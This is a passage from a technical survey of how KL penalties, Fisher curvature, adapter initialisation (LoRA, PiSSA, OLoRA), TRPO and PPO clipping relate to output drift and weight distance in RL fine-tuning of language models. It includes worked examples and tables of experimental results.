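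Some of the 7,000 weights were larger than the super weight. If they were typically even a tenth of its size, zeroing them all moved the model about eight times as far in weight space as zeroing the super weight did.

The super weight multiplies an already unusually large input, producing an enormous activation that skip connections carry through all later layers at the same size whatever the prompt. Zeroing the weight shrank this activation by 75% and shifted probability towards common words and punctuation. The probability of a comma, for example, rose about tenfold. When Yu and colleagues restored the activation without restoring the weight, the model regained only about 42% of the lost accuracy, so the weight must have other effects.

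The Fisher matrix F helps explain why a small change to such a weight can move the outputs a lot. Suppose a weight multiplies input x_c and adds the result to output r. At one token position, the gradient of the log-probability with respect to the weight is δ_r x_c, where δ_r is the gradient with respect to that output. The weight's diagonal entry in F is roughly the average of δ_r²x_c², so an input 1,000 times the usual size makes the entry a million times as large, other things being equal. *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag, 2026) makes a similar argument about the curvature of the training loss, taking the factor of 1,000 from earlier work on outlier activations.

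Zeroing a weight changes it by its full size, though, so the damage doesn't measure the curvature at the starting point. Enlarging the super weight even improved accuracy slightly. The 1,200-update RL run described earlier could move a weight by only about 0.0012, far too little to remove a large one. Pruning, coarse rounding or a corrupted file is more likely to cause this kind of failure.

Later tests support part of the original finding. Subramanian and colleagues zeroed the published super weights in five models, and perplexity rose enormously in all of them. In OLMo-1B, zeroing two weights raised it from 13.1 to 47,951. In five other models, including Llama-3.2-3B and Gemma-2-9B, zeroing the two largest weights of the same type had no measurable effect. They conclude that super weights are not universal, but they chose the weights in this second group by size rather than by the activation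 spikes that identified the originals. The result shows that size is a poor guide to influence, but those five models may still have super weights.

They also fine-tuned small sets of weights in OLMo-1B on multiple-choice science questions. Training 4,096 weights that they classed as super weights cut accuracy from 60.7% to 26.3%, close to guessing. Training 4,096 random weights in the same type of matrix raised accuracy to 64.2%. Both runs used a version of Adam with the same learning rate, so they probably moved the weights by similar distances, although the paper doesn't report the distances. Most of the 4,096 can't be super weights in the original sense, because Yu and colleagues found only two in this model. The random-weight result comes from a single seed.

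### Adapters that start in the largest singular directions

The largest singular directions of a weight matrix are plausibly steep, because the matrix amplifies its input most along them. *Demystifying Singular Defects in Large Language Models* (Wang et al., 2025) also found that leading singular vectors trigger unusually large token activations. Two groups tested whether these directions are steep by pushing RL updates into them.

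Standard LoRA, which adds BA to a frozen matrix W, starts A with random entries and B at zero. A variant called PiSSA instead starts from the r largest singular values of W and their singular vectors:

B₀ = U_r Σ_r^½,  A₀ = Σ_r^½ V_rᵀ

Here Σ_r holds the singular values, and U_r and V_r hold the output and input directions. PiSSA freezes the remainder, W − B₀A₀, so the model's outputs are unchanged at the start of training.

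Zhu and colleagues compared LoRA and PiSSA adapters on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small reasoning model. They trained it on mathematics problems for 200 steps, with ranks of 8, 32 and 64 and learning rates of 0.00001, 0.00005 and 0.0001. PiSSA gave no clear improvement over LoRA. Training with PiSSA often collapsed early at the higher learning rates, while LoRA was more stable. They found the same pattern in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct at rank 64. The training algorithm was DAPO, which has no KL penalty but uses clipping to remove the incentive to change a token's probability too far in one update.

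Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) examined the collapse in more detail in *Geometry-Preserving Orthonormal Initialization for Low-Rank Adaptation in RLVR*. They trained the same 1.5-billion-parameter model with DAPO for 500 steps, using rank 16 and a learning rate of 0.00001. They added a form of OLoRA that starts in PiSSA's directions but leaves out the singular values, so B₀ = U_r and A₀ = V_rᵀ. They also tested adapters that start in the smallest singular directions. The table shows the results at a constant learning rate.

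| Adapter | Starting directions | Scaled by singular values? | KL during training | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | Random | No | Low | Stable |
| PiSSA | Largest | Yes | Highest | Collapsed |
| OLoRA | Largest | No | Much lower than PiSSA | Later, milder collapse |
| MiLoRA | Smallest | Yes | Above LoRA | Collapsed |
| OLoRA-tail | Smallest | No | Close to LoRA | Close to LoRA |

This KL compares the policy being updated with the one that generated the responses, so it measures drift between updates rather than distance from the starting model.

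PiSSA also takes longer steps, so its extra KL is not all due to steepness. For a small plain gradient step, the first change in W is

−η(B₀B₀ᵀG + GA₀ᵀA₀)

where G is the gradient with respect to W. PiSSA's starting matrices bring the singular values into both terms. Zhang and colleagues prove that its first step is therefore at least σ_r times as long as OLoRA's, to leading order, where σ_r is the smallest singular value that the adapter keeps.

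Their runs used AdamW, which weakens this effect. Adam's first step changes each entry of A and B by about the learning rate, so the change in W grows roughly with the square root of the singular values. If the singular values were all 25, PiSSA's first step would be 25 times as long as OLoRA's with plain gradients and about five times as long with Adam. In the quadratic regime, even a step five times as long would multiply the KL by 25 if the KL were equally steep in both directions.

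Comparing OLoRA with LoRA is a better test of whether direction matters. OLoRA eventually collapsed and LoRA did not, which is some evidence that the largest singular directions are riskier. But both of OLoRA's matrices receive gradients from the first step, whereas LoRA's A receives none until B has moved away from zero. For a square matrix, this makes OLoRA's first Adam step about 1.4 times as long as LoRA's.

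MiLoRA's collapse is harder to explain. Its starting adapter had an average norm of 5.11 at rank 16, which implies a typical singular value of about 1.3. Scaling by values of that size would lengthen the first step by only about 30% with plain gradients, and by less with Adam, yet removing the scaling nearly eliminated the instability. If the smallest singular directions were flat, starting there should not have made training unstable.

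Starting in the largest directions was not always harmful either. Zhang and colleagues' LoRA-RLPO initialises A with the unscaled top singular vectors and B with zeros. With a decaying learning rate, it averaged 65.0% on five mathematics benchmarks, compared with 62.4% for LoRA, 51.7% for MiLoRA and 4.6% for PiSSA. Its KL was about as low as LoRA's or lower.

The 1.5-billion-parameter runs had no KL penalty. A further experiment trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct using GRPO with a KL coefficient of β = 0.001, and PiSSA still trailed LoRA, averaging 24.7% against 30.4%. PiSSA scored 55.6% on grade-school mathematics with a standard deviation of 44.0, which suggests that only some runs collapsed. The β was too small for this experiment to test a strong penalty.

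The adapter experiments show that the starting point and step size can greatly affect KL and stability. They are weaker evidence that KL rises steeply along the largest singular directions, because neither paper compares KL at equal weight distances.

### Training only the principal weights

Another result from Zhu and colleagues conflicts with the idea that principal weights mark steep directions. They trained the 1.5-billion-parameter model while freezing half the weights in its linear layers. Training only the principal half raised the KL from the starting model more slowly than ordinary training did. After 320 steps, this model averaged 53.8% on four mathematics benchmarks, compared with 55.4% after training only the other half and 57.4% after training all the weights.

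They interpret the slow rise in KL as a sign of blocked learning. According to the Fisher formula, however, a lower KL means that the weights moved less far or in flatter directions. If the principal weights were steep and moved as far as the others, the KL should have risen faster.

Rounding could have reduced the movement of principal weights, because they tend to be large, and a large weight has to move further than a small one before its stored bfloat16 value changes. The table assumes that every update moves the weight in the same direction by the learning rate, 0.000001.

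| Weight | Movement needed | Updates needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 0.000015 | 15 |
| 0.02 | 0.000061 | 61 |
| 0.1 | 0.00024 | 244 |
| 0.6 | 0.0020 | 1,950 |

The run had 320 steps with four updates each, or 1,280 updates in total. If the updates pointed in random directions, a weight would typically end up about 0.000036 from its starting value. In bfloat16, that would change most weights of 0.005, some of 0.02, and almost none of 0.1. Rounding could therefore have delayed the rise in KL even if the 32-bit weights had moved as far as in the other runs.

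The mask sizes suggest that this is at most part of the explanation. Another run trained only low-magnitude weights, which made up 58.6% of the total. Together with the non-principal half, they covered 74.0% of all weights, so 24.0% were both principal and low-magnitude. Nearly half the principal weights were therefore low-magnitude, compared with 69% of the non-principal weights. The principal weights were larger on average, but many were small enough for rounding to matter less.

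Zhu and colleagues also cite work in which storing weights in 32 bits left far fewer of them unchanged but didn't improve task performance. That suggests rounding wasn't limiting learning much in ordinary training, although it doesn't test the principal-only case. Repeating the masked runs with 32-bit weights throughout, and dividing the KL by ‖Δ‖², would separate the effect of rounding from that of curvature. Until someone does this, principal weights are a doubtful proxy for steep directions.

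The slow principal-only run and the PiSSA collapses are compatible, because the adapter experiments used learning rates 10 to 100 times higher. An adapter can also avoid the rounding of large weights in W, because the program can add the adapter's output to the frozen layer's output without changing W.

### Prompts outside the KL measurement

As in the earlier example of legal questions, a small weight change can barely affect the outputs on the training prompts but change them a lot on others. If the average KL is K and a group of prompts makes up a share s of the measured positions, the group's average KL is at most K/s, because KL is never negative. The average sets no limit on the KL for prompts left out of the measurement.

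Ye, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR*, used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on Countdown, a number puzzle. In a second version of each run, they reduced each weight matrix's accumulated update to its largest singular component every ten steps. These runs scored only slightly lower than ordinary GRPO on Countdown test problems, but clearly lower on a separate safety benchmark.

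They then applied a similar change once, after training, to public models. For each matrix, they kept only the largest component of the RL update and scaled it to the original update's norm, so the weight distance stayed the same. Earlier work they cite found that such rank-1 models reason almost as well as the full RL models. The table shows scores in other areas before and after the change.

| Model | Instruction following | General knowledge (MMLU) | Safety |
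|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-R1 | 78.2 → 74.6 | 74.3 → 71.2 | 77.4 → 73.2 |
| DeepMath-Zero-7B | 38.7 → 31.6 | 78.0 → 74.8 | 82.3 → 78.5 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-DAPO | 53.4 → 46.7 | 86.5 → 83.4 | 86.6 → 82.2 |
| Qwen3-8B-DAPO-Math | 52.0 → 55.0 | 76.6 → 73.9 | 54.9 → 51.1 |
| Llama3.1-8B-Thinking-R1 | 60.9 → 57.7 | 61.5 → 67.8 | 45.2 → 66.1 |

Most scores fell in the first four models. The Llama model, whose training also included SFT, improved on knowledge and safety.

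Ye and colleagues conclude that the discarded components preserve abilities outside mathematics, but the scaling could also explain the results. The largest component accounts for little of the update's squared norm. If its share were 4%, scaling it to match the original norm would multiply its size by 5 and, in the quadratic regime, the KL it produces on its own by 25. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which has none of the discarded components, scored 78.7 on instruction following and 78.3 on safety, higher than the rank-1 version of Qwen2.5-7B-R1. If the RL model was trained from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the enlarged component lowered the scores, and the discarded ones had at most been offsetting its effect.

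These experiments measured accuracy rather than KL. The models' answers to mathematics problems may have changed more than their scores did, so the results don't prove that the change produced almost no KL on the training task.

### How a KL penalty and a distance limit treat steep changes

When two weight changes have the same length, a penalty on weight distance is the same for both, but a KL penalty is larger for the one that moves the outputs more on the sampled prompts. A large enough reward can still outweigh that larger penalty.

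The KL penalty does not directly discourage changes to the outputs on prompts outside training. A limit on weight distance applies whatever the prompt, but often gives a weak guarantee. If the limit is d, the KL on a new set of prompts can still reach ½λmax d² in the quadratic regime, where λmax is the top eigenvalue of the Fisher matrix for those prompts. Developers can instead add other prompts to the KL penalty, as Turner and colleagues did in the medical-advice experiment, although their narrow solution needed a larger norm.

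### Checks to run

If both checkpoints are available, it is best to measure the KL directly. The update was steep if its KL is much higher than that of the random-noise control described earlier.

Restoring one weight matrix at a time to its original values, and measuring the KL again each time, can locate the cause. If restoring one matrix removes most of the divergence, the same test can be repeated on parts of that matrix. The separate effects may not sum to the total divergence, because a change in one layer can offset a change in another.

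Yu and colleagues show that candidate super weights can be found with a single forward pass. They look for an MLP down-projection, the matrix that produces the block's output, with a large spike in both its input and its output. The positions of the two spikes identify the weight. Its value can then be compared between the two checkpoints, and restoring it alone tests whether the KL falls.

For a PiSSA adapter, the weight change is BA − B₀A₀, where B₀A₀ is the adapter's product at initialisation. Using BA alone would count part of the original matrix as movement and make the outputs look less sensitive to the weight change than they are. Loading the adapter onto the original W instead of the frozen remainder would include that part twice, which could change the outputs sharply even before any training.

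Running the trained model with both 32-bit and bfloat16 weights shows how much of the change rounding removes. If the KL is much larger in 32-bit, the 32-bit weights are better for judging the steepness of the full update, and the bfloat16 weights are better for judging the model users will run.

A final check is to measure the KL separately for each kind of prompt the model will receive, including kinds missing from training, then report the values for each group and inspect the prompts with the largest KL.

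## Reading a KL penalty as a trust region or a natural-gradient step

Some researchers describe a KL penalty as a trust region, which limits how far one update may move the policy. Others describe it as a natural-gradient step, which raises the reward as fast as possible per unit of KL. Both descriptions come from the Fisher approximation. They work well for a single small step but much less well for a real run of hundreds or thousands of Adam steps, and neither implies a limit on the Euclidean distance between weights.

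### The natural-gradient step

A small weight change Δ raises the expected reward by about gᵀΔ, where g is the gradient of the reward. It also produces a KL of about ½ΔᵀFΔ, so the KL-regularised objective changes by

gᵀΔ − (β/2) ΔᵀFΔ

At the maximum, the derivative with respect to Δ is zero. This gives g = βFΔ, so the best step is

Δ = F⁻¹g / β

The vector F⁻¹g is the natural gradient. Doubling β halves the step and quarters its KL, gᵀF⁻¹g/(2β²). *Optimization Methods for Large-Scale Machine Learning* (2016) derives the same direction by limiting the step's size instead of adding a penalty, with a Lagrange multiplier in place of β.

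Along an eigenvector of F with eigenvalue λ, the step has length g/(βλ), where g is now the gradient's component in that direction. The reward and the penalty balance at this length, as the section on the Fisher matrix showed. Dividing by λ makes the step long in flat directions, where λ is small.

The gradient is also smaller in flat directions, but not by enough to cancel this effect. If the rewards have standard deviation σ, the gradient along an eigenvector is at most σ√λ, so the natural-gradient step is at most σ/(β√λ). For eigenvalues of 4 and 0.0001, the longest possible steps are 0.5σ/β and 100σ/β, and both would produce the same KL, σ²/(2β²).

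If some eigenvalues are zero, F has no inverse. The equation g = βFΔ still has solutions, because the policy gradient has no component along an exactly flat direction, but there are infinitely many, and they differ by movement along the flat directions. Software usually adds a small constant to every eigenvalue, called damping, to make the matrix invertible. Damping also shortens the steps in nearly flat directions.

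### Why the parameterisation does not matter

Suppose we describe the same model with different weights φ, and a small change in φ changes the original weights by Δθ = AΔφ for some invertible matrix A. In the new weights, the gradient is Aᵀg and the Fisher matrix is AᵀFA. The natural-gradient step is therefore

Δφ = (AᵀFA)⁻¹Aᵀg / β = A⁻¹F⁻¹g / β

Multiplying by A gives F⁻¹g/β, the original step. Both versions change the outputs in the same way, at least for steps small enough that A stays constant.

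The earlier two-weight model, with logit w₁w₂, has identical outputs at (1, 1) and (10, 0.1). A plain gradient step with the same learning rate changes the logit 50 times as much at (10, 0.1), because the logit is more sensitive to w₂ there. A natural-gradient step changes the logit equally at both points.

The weights still move by different amounts. The shortest step that changes the logit by 0.1 has length 0.071 at (1, 1) and 0.010 at (10, 0.1), although both steps produce a KL of about 0.001 nats. Even if training used exact natural-gradient steps with a known KL, the KL would not determine how far the weights moved.

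### From Amari to TRPO

The natural gradient is older than its use in reinforcement learning. Martens's *New insights and perspectives on the natural gradient method* (2014) builds on Shun-ichi Amari's *Natural gradient works efficiently in learning* (1998). In *Revisiting Natural Gradient for Deep Networks* (2013), Pascanu and Bengio tested the method on deep networks and connected it to several other training algorithms.

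Sham Kakade applied the natural gradient to RL policies in 2001, using a fixed step size. *Trust Region Policy Optimization* (Schulman, Levine and colleagues, 2015) introduced TRPO, which limits the KL of each update.

They began with a guarantee. A new policy's performance is at least its estimated performance minus C times the largest KL in any situation, where

C = 4εγ/(1 − γ)²

Here ε is the largest advantage in absolute value. An action's advantage is how much better it turns out than the policy's average action in the same situation. The discount factor γ sets how much later rewards count. With γ = 0.99, C is about 39,600ε, and a penalty that strong would allow only tiny steps. They therefore replaced the penalty with a limit δ on the average KL, which they set to 0.01 in all their experiments.

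*Reinforcement Learning* (2024) and *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) also describe the algorithm. One update works as follows:

1. Sample actions from the current policy and estimate their advantages.
2. Compute g, the gradient of the surrogate objective. The surrogate is the average advantage after weighting each action by its new probability divided by its old one.
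3. Solve Fv = g with the conjugate gradient method, which needs only products of F with vectors and never stores F.
4. Multiply v by √(2δ/vᵀFv), which makes the predicted KL equal to δ.
5. Measure the actual surrogate and KL on the same data. If the surrogate has not improved or the KL is above δ, shorten the step and measure again. If no step passes, keep the old policy.
6. Discard the data and collect a new batch.

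The fifth step is a line search. *The Definitive Guide to Policy Gradients in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains that TRPO needs it because the approximate solution can exceed the KL limit or fail to improve the surrogate. For example, suppose the two-weight model is at (10, 0.1), the reward favours "no", and δ is 0.01. The proposed step lowers the logit from 1 to 0.681, which gives a true KL of 0.0105 nats, so the line search rejects it. A step half as long has a KL of about 0.0026 nats and passes.

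With a fixed β, doubling the gradient doubles the step and quadruples its KL. TRPO rescales the step so that its predicted KL is δ whatever the gradient's size. Schulman and colleagues found that this mattered in their robotics experiments. TRPO learned to make simulated robots swim, hop and walk, while the natural gradient with a fixed step size did well on the two easier problems but never produced a hopping or walking gait that moved forward.

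"Trust Region Policy Optimization" (TRPO) points out that replacing the KL limit with a limit on ½‖Δ‖², where Δ is the change in weights, gives the ordinary policy gradient. TRPO uses the KL limit, so it controls how much the outputs change but doesn't directly control how far the weights move.

### PPO's ratio clipping

TRPO needs repeated products with the Fisher matrix and extra runs of the policy for each line search. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, introduced PPO as a simpler method that uses only ordinary gradients. For each sampled action or token, let ρ be its new probability divided by its probability when the batch was sampled, and let A be its advantage. PPO maximises the average of

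min( ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A )

where the clip function replaces any ratio outside the range with the nearest end of the range. (This ε is a setting, typically 0.2, and has no connection to the ε in TRPO's guarantee.)

Suppose a token starts with a probability of 0.10 and has a positive advantage. With ε = 0.2, its gradient becomes zero once its probability exceeds 0.12. If the probability falls below 0.08, the gradient still pushes it back up. If the advantage is negative, the gradient becomes zero once the probability falls below 0.08.

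Clipping removes the incentive to push the ratio further outside the range, but it doesn't keep the ratio inside it. A token at 0.13 has no gradient pulling it back to 0.12, and updates for other tokens can push it higher because they change the same weights. On the first update after sampling, every ratio is exactly 1, so clipping has no effect whatever the learning rate. *Stabilizing Policy Optimization via Logits Convexity* (2026) describes clipping as a heuristic constraint.

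In the PPO experiments, Schulman and colleagues compared clipping with KL penalties on seven simulated robotics tasks, using three random seeds for each. They scaled the scores so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1.

| Method | Best average score |
|---|---|
| Clipping (ε = 0.2) | 0.82 |
| Adaptive KL penalty | 0.74 |
| Fixed KL penalty | 0.72 |
| No clipping or penalty | −0.39 |

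The KL penalties in this comparison measure departure from the previous policy. The adaptive version doubles β when an update's KL is more than 1.5 times the target and halves β when it is less than the target divided by 1.5. Ziegler and colleagues' controller for language models also adjusted β, but it used the KL from the original model. The phrase "PPO with a KL penalty" in a paper could therefore refer to a penalty measured from either the previous policy or the original model.

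### Three limits that are easy to confuse

| Limit | Starting point | Can the KL build up over a run? | What it implies for the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty toward a fixed reference | The frozen reference | The penalty covers the total, so it opposes the build-up | It discourages a large total Fisher norm but sets no maximum, and Euclidean distance has no limit |
| KL limit per update | The policy just before the update | Yes | Each step's Fisher norm is at most about √(2δ), and Euclidean distance depends on the curvature |
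| Ratio clipping | The policy that produced the batch | Yes | It sets no firm limit on either distance |

A run can use more than one of these. GRPO, for example, has both clipping and a penalty toward a reference. A low logged KL in such a run could come from either of them or from a small learning rate.

A large enough reward can outweigh a KL penalty toward a fixed reference, so the penalty is not a trust region in the strict sense. If developers reset the reference during training, the KL from the original model can build up across resets.

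The limits also interact. Gao and colleagues note that PPO's surrogate objective implicitly penalizes departure from a recent policy. In a well-tuned implementation, this penalty makes the KL from the initial model grow much more slowly, even though the algorithm doesn't measure that KL.

### Does clipping limit the KL to order ε²?

Zhu and colleagues ran most of their experiments with DAPO and no KL penalty, and they argue that clipping still limits the KL of each update. Their lemma assumes that every ratio in the batch stays between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. The log-ratio of each sampled token is then at most −log(1 − ε) in size, so for a response of T tokens

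KL ≤ T · (−log(1 − ε))

With ε = 0.2, this is 0.223 nats per token, or 223 nats for a 1,000-token response. The bound is proportional to ε when ε is small. They add that it tightens to order ε² for small steps when the advantages average to zero, but they only sketch this part of the proof.

The ε² rate does hold under a stronger assumption. Suppose the ratio stays within the range for every token in the vocabulary, including those that were never sampled. Because the probabilities must still sum to one, the first-order terms cancel, and the KL at each position is at most

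½[(1 + ε) log(1 + ε) + (1 − ε) log(1 − ε)] ≈ ε²/2

This is 0.020 nats per token at ε = 0.2, and it requires no assumptions about the advantages. A 1,000-token response could still reach 20 nats in one update.

Clipping does not guarantee that this assumption holds, because it applies only to the sampled token's ratio at each position. Suppose three tokens have probabilities of 0.50, 0.49 and 0.01, and the first is sampled. If an update swaps the probabilities of the other two, the sampled token's ratio stays at exactly 1, but the KL at that position is 1.87 nats. The sampled tokens' ratios can also leave the clipping range, as described above.

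Clipping can fail in practice. When Melo and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model with GRPO at a high learning rate, reusing each batch two or five times, the standard ε of 0.2 did not prevent the policy from collapsing. Tighter clipping made training more stable but lowered the model's performance, and this trade-off was worse with more reuse.

As evidence for their claim, Zhu and colleagues plot the per-token KL during a DAPO run without a KL penalty, and it rises steadily. A steady rise is compatible with a limit on each update, but it doesn't show a limit on the total. It also doesn't show that clipping kept the updates small, since the learning rate of 0.000001 could have done so by itself.

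### How small updates add up

Suppose a run has 100 updates, each with a KL of 0.0001 nats from the policy before it. Each update then has a Fisher norm of √0.0002, or about 0.014. If F stays roughly constant, the KL between the first and last policies is half the squared Fisher norm of the summed updates, so it depends on the angles between the updates.

If all the updates point the same way, their norms add up to 1.41 and the total KL is 1 nat. If they are orthogonal in the Fisher norm, their squared norms add up and the total KL is 0.01 nats. If they cancel out, the total KL is zero. An average cosine similarity of just 0.1 between updates gives a total of about 0.11 nats, 11 times the orthogonal value.

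These figures could be per response or per token. A total of 1 nat over a 1,000-token response averages 0.001 nats per token, where the Fisher formula can work well. But 1 nat per token would be outside the range where Felicio found the formula accurate for random noise.

The weight distance depends on a different set of angles. Suppose each update moves the weights by 0.00707 in a steep direction (eigenvalue 4), alternating between forwards and backwards, and by 0.01 in a flat direction (eigenvalue 0.0001), always forwards. Each update has a KL of 0.0001 nats, nearly all of it from the steep direction. After 100 updates, the steep movements have cancelled and the flat ones have added up to a distance of 1. The KL between the starting and final models is 0.00005 nats, half that of a single update.

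A per-update KL limit can therefore hold throughout a run, and the final KL can be tiny, while the weights drift a long way.

### How the KL grows in practice

Gao and colleagues found that KL grew roughly quadratically without a penalty. This matches the case above in which all the updates point the same way, where 100 updates give about 10,000 times the KL of one.

"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" also tests KL penalties toward the initial model. The penalty made the gold reward level off earlier, but it did not change the gold reward at any given KL. The paper compares this effect to early stopping and warns that the result could be sensitive to training settings. If the comparison is right, a penalized run and a shorter unpenalized one can have the same KL and gold reward, but their weights may be at different distances from the initial weights.

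Ma, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning with an Online Refiner*, compared three kinds of run more directly, using PPO to train Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on dialogue and on programming problems.

| Constraint | KL from the original model | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| KL penalty toward the original model | Levelled off early | Levelled off |
| None beyond PPO | Spiked late in training | Rose, then collapsed |
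| Online refiner | Rose steadily | Rose steadily |

The refiner is the original model, prompted to correct the policy's responses while changing them as little as possible. The policy then learns from the corrected response if its reward is higher. This acts as an anchor that moves with the policy.

The second row is further evidence that clipping does not limit the total KL. All three versions used PPO, and the one with no constraint besides clipping still collapsed.

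Ma and colleagues interpret the early plateau as the policy reaching the edge of a trust region. But a KL penalty sets no hard limit on KL, and one would also expect a plateau when the gradients of the reward and the penalty balance. They also say that the steady rise in KL confirms that the policy keeps exploring new regions of parameter space. The rise shows that the outputs kept changing, but they would have to measure the weights directly to show how far those moved.

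### The exact optimum determines outputs, not weights

A run with a fixed-reference penalty has a definite target: the ideal policy π* from the first section, which is proportional to π_ref · exp(R/β), where R is the reward. For any policy π, and for each prompt, the objective equals

J(π) = β log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*)

The normalising constant Z doesn't depend on π, so maximising the objective is the same as minimising the KL from the policy to π*. Korbak and colleagues identify this as variational inference, in which a model approximates a target distribution as closely as it can. They add that there may be no setting of the network's weights that produces π* exactly.

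When the network can represent π*, it can often do so with many different sets of weights. In the two-weight model, suppose "yes" earns a reward of 1, "no" earns 0, and β is 1. If the starting logit is 1, the optimal logit is 1 + 1/β = 2. The weights (1.41, 1.41), (1, 2) and (10, 0.2) all give that logit, so they are equally good solutions, but their distances from (1, 1) are 0.59, 1 and 9.04.

The natural-gradient step is a linear approximation to this optimum. To reach π*, the log-probability of each response must change by R/β minus a constant. A small weight change Δ changes it by about Δᵀs(y), where s(y) is the score. Choosing Δ to minimise the average squared difference between the required and actual changes gives FΔ = g/β, which is the natural-gradient equation.

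In the example, the shortest natural-gradient step goes from (1, 1) to (1.5, 1.5), where the logit is 2.25 instead of the optimum's 2. With β = 0.05, the optimum has a logit of 21, but the step goes to (11, 11), where the logit is 121. The approximation is good only when R/β varies little between responses.

Zhu and colleagues also use the exact optimum, π*, to argue that each update is limited. They treat the updated model as the best fit to π* and show that, for small updates, its KL from the old policy cannot be much larger than that of π*. But one Adam step does not produce a best fit, and their DAPO runs used β = 0, where the formula for π* no longer applies and the best policy puts all its probability on the highest-reward responses.

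### Where the natural-gradient reading of RLHF fails

The natural-gradient formula has β in the denominator, so lowering β from 1 to 0.001 makes the step 1,000 times as long. In RLHF, the learning rate sets the step size instead. Changing β has no effect on the first update, because training starts at the reference model, where the KL has no gradient. Later in training, β changes the balance between reward and penalty. Adam divides out the overall scale of the gradient, so multiplying the reward and β by the same number leaves its steps almost unchanged.

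The direction of the step differs too. Suppose two weights line up with eigenvectors of F with eigenvalues 4 and 0.0001, and the reward gradient is 2 for the first weight and 0.01 for the second. The table compares one step of each method, with learning rate η.

| Method | Steep weight | Flat weight | Flat step ÷ steep step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 2η | 0.01η | 1/200 |
| Adam (first step) | η | η | 1 |
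| Natural gradient | 0.5/β | 100/β | 200 |

Adam moves further in the flat direction, relative to the steep one, than plain gradient steps do, but much less far than the natural gradient does. It also rescales each weight separately, while F⁻¹ accounts for interactions between weights.

The natural-gradient reading is easier to defend as a description of where training ends up than of what each step does. If g and F stayed constant, training with the penalty would eventually settle at F⁻¹g/β, but it would move very slowly in flat directions, as in the earlier comparison with springs. With ηβ = 0.01, 1,200 plain gradient steps would cover 0.12% of the distance in the flat direction. Because the natural-gradient solution is often furthest from the reference in flat directions, stopping early can leave the weights much closer to the reference than the formula predicts.

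The values of β that developers use also put the end point far outside the small-step limit, where a linear approximation is accurate. If rewards are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the optimal policy has a KL of σ²/(2β²) from the reference model. With σ = 1 and β = 0.05, this is 200 nats per response, and a response whose reward is one standard deviation above the mean becomes e²⁰, or about 490 million, times as likely relative to an average one.

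Bai and colleagues used β = 0.001, for which the same formula gives 500,000 nats. This isn't a realistic forecast, because real rewards don't follow a normal distribution that far into the tail. But their KL typically stayed below 100 nats, which suggests that training stopped long before the reward and the penalty balanced. The natural-gradient solution for that β would therefore be a poor guide to their final weights.

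### Methods that use curvature or revise the trust region

Melo and colleagues' method, CAPO, uses the Fisher matrix without taking natural-gradient steps. They cite earlier work that applied natural gradients to other deep RL problems through K-FAC, a compressed approximation of the matrix, but judge that even K-FAC would need too much memory for a large language model. CAPO instead models only the network's final layer.

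For each token in a batch, CAPO simulates the Adam step that the token alone would cause in the final layer. It predicts the KL that step would cause from ½ΔᵀFΔ, and the change in the objective from the objective's gradient and Hessian. If either prediction is outside a set range, CAPO drops the token. It then uses the remaining tokens in an ordinary GRPO update with Adam.

They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics problems for 100 steps, with five random seeds. The aggressive setting used five times the usual learning rate and one-twelfth the usual batch size. GRPO and two other methods collapsed in this setting, while CAPO remained stable. CAPO needed one-thirtieth as many responses as GRPO at the usual settings on the MATH dataset, and one-ninth as many on a set of eight benchmarks. It rejected at most about 8% of tokens, a share that soon fell below 2%, and took less than 3% of training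 time.

Much of the 30-fold gain comes from the aggressive settings, which also made the other methods learn faster before they collapsed. CAPO made those settings usable. The final-layer estimate of KL rose sharply in the unstable runs and stayed low in the stable ones.

The paper's guarantee that each update improves the policy does not apply at these settings. The guarantee requires the predicted improvement to exceed a constant times the square root of the KL threshold. With the paper's threshold of 0.0001 and responses of up to 1,024 tokens, the predicted improvement would have to exceed about 8,600 times the largest possible advantage. The objective cannot change by more than 1,024 times that advantage, so no update could meet the requirement. The evidence for CAPO therefore comes from the experiments, which cover one base model and short runs.

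Melo and colleagues also tried a KL penalty toward the base model in the aggressive setting. Only a strong penalty (β = 1) helped prevent collapse, and it lowered accuracy. They point out that the penalty's gradient contains the log-ratio between the two policies, which grows without limit as the base model's probability for a token approaches zero. They measured very large gradients in these runs. The Fisher formula predicts a smooth, spring-like pull near the reference, but further away the penalty can destabilize training.

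Zhang and colleagues' work on KL-regularised policy gradients corrected a different error, this one in GRPO's KL term. GRPO can update the policy several times on responses sampled from an older policy, but its KL term treats them as if they came from the current one. The correct term multiplies each token's KL estimate by the ratio of the token's current probability to its old one. Without this ratio, the gradient generally doesn't match the objective that GRPO is meant to maximise.

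Their method, RPG, includes this correction, a new form of clipping and periodic updates to the reference policy. It scored up to 6 percentage points higher than DAPO on the AIME mathematics competitions of 2024 and 2025. With responses of up to 8,000 tokens, it reached 52% on AIME 2025, compared with 47% for the official Qwen3-4B-Instruct model. The periodic updates are meant to let the policy move well away from the initial checkpoint, so RPG's penalty limits neither the total KL nor the total weight distance.

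The refiner from Ma and colleagues also doesn't use a fixed anchor. When they added it to DAPO, a 1.5-billion-parameter coding model scored 30.8% higher in relative terms than with DAPO alone, averaged over four programming benchmarks.

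## Judging whether the KL penalty is what keeps RL-trained weights close

The evidence so far suggests that the KL penalty, though often credited, is not the main reason RL usually changes a language model's weights very little. Runs without a penalty leave about as many weights unchanged as runs with one. A low learning rate, a limited number of updates and noisy gradients can explain most of the small movement, and rounding makes the changes look sparser than they are. Nobody seems to have published weight distances for runs that differ only in the penalty coefficient β, which would be the most direct test.

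### Runs with and without a penalty

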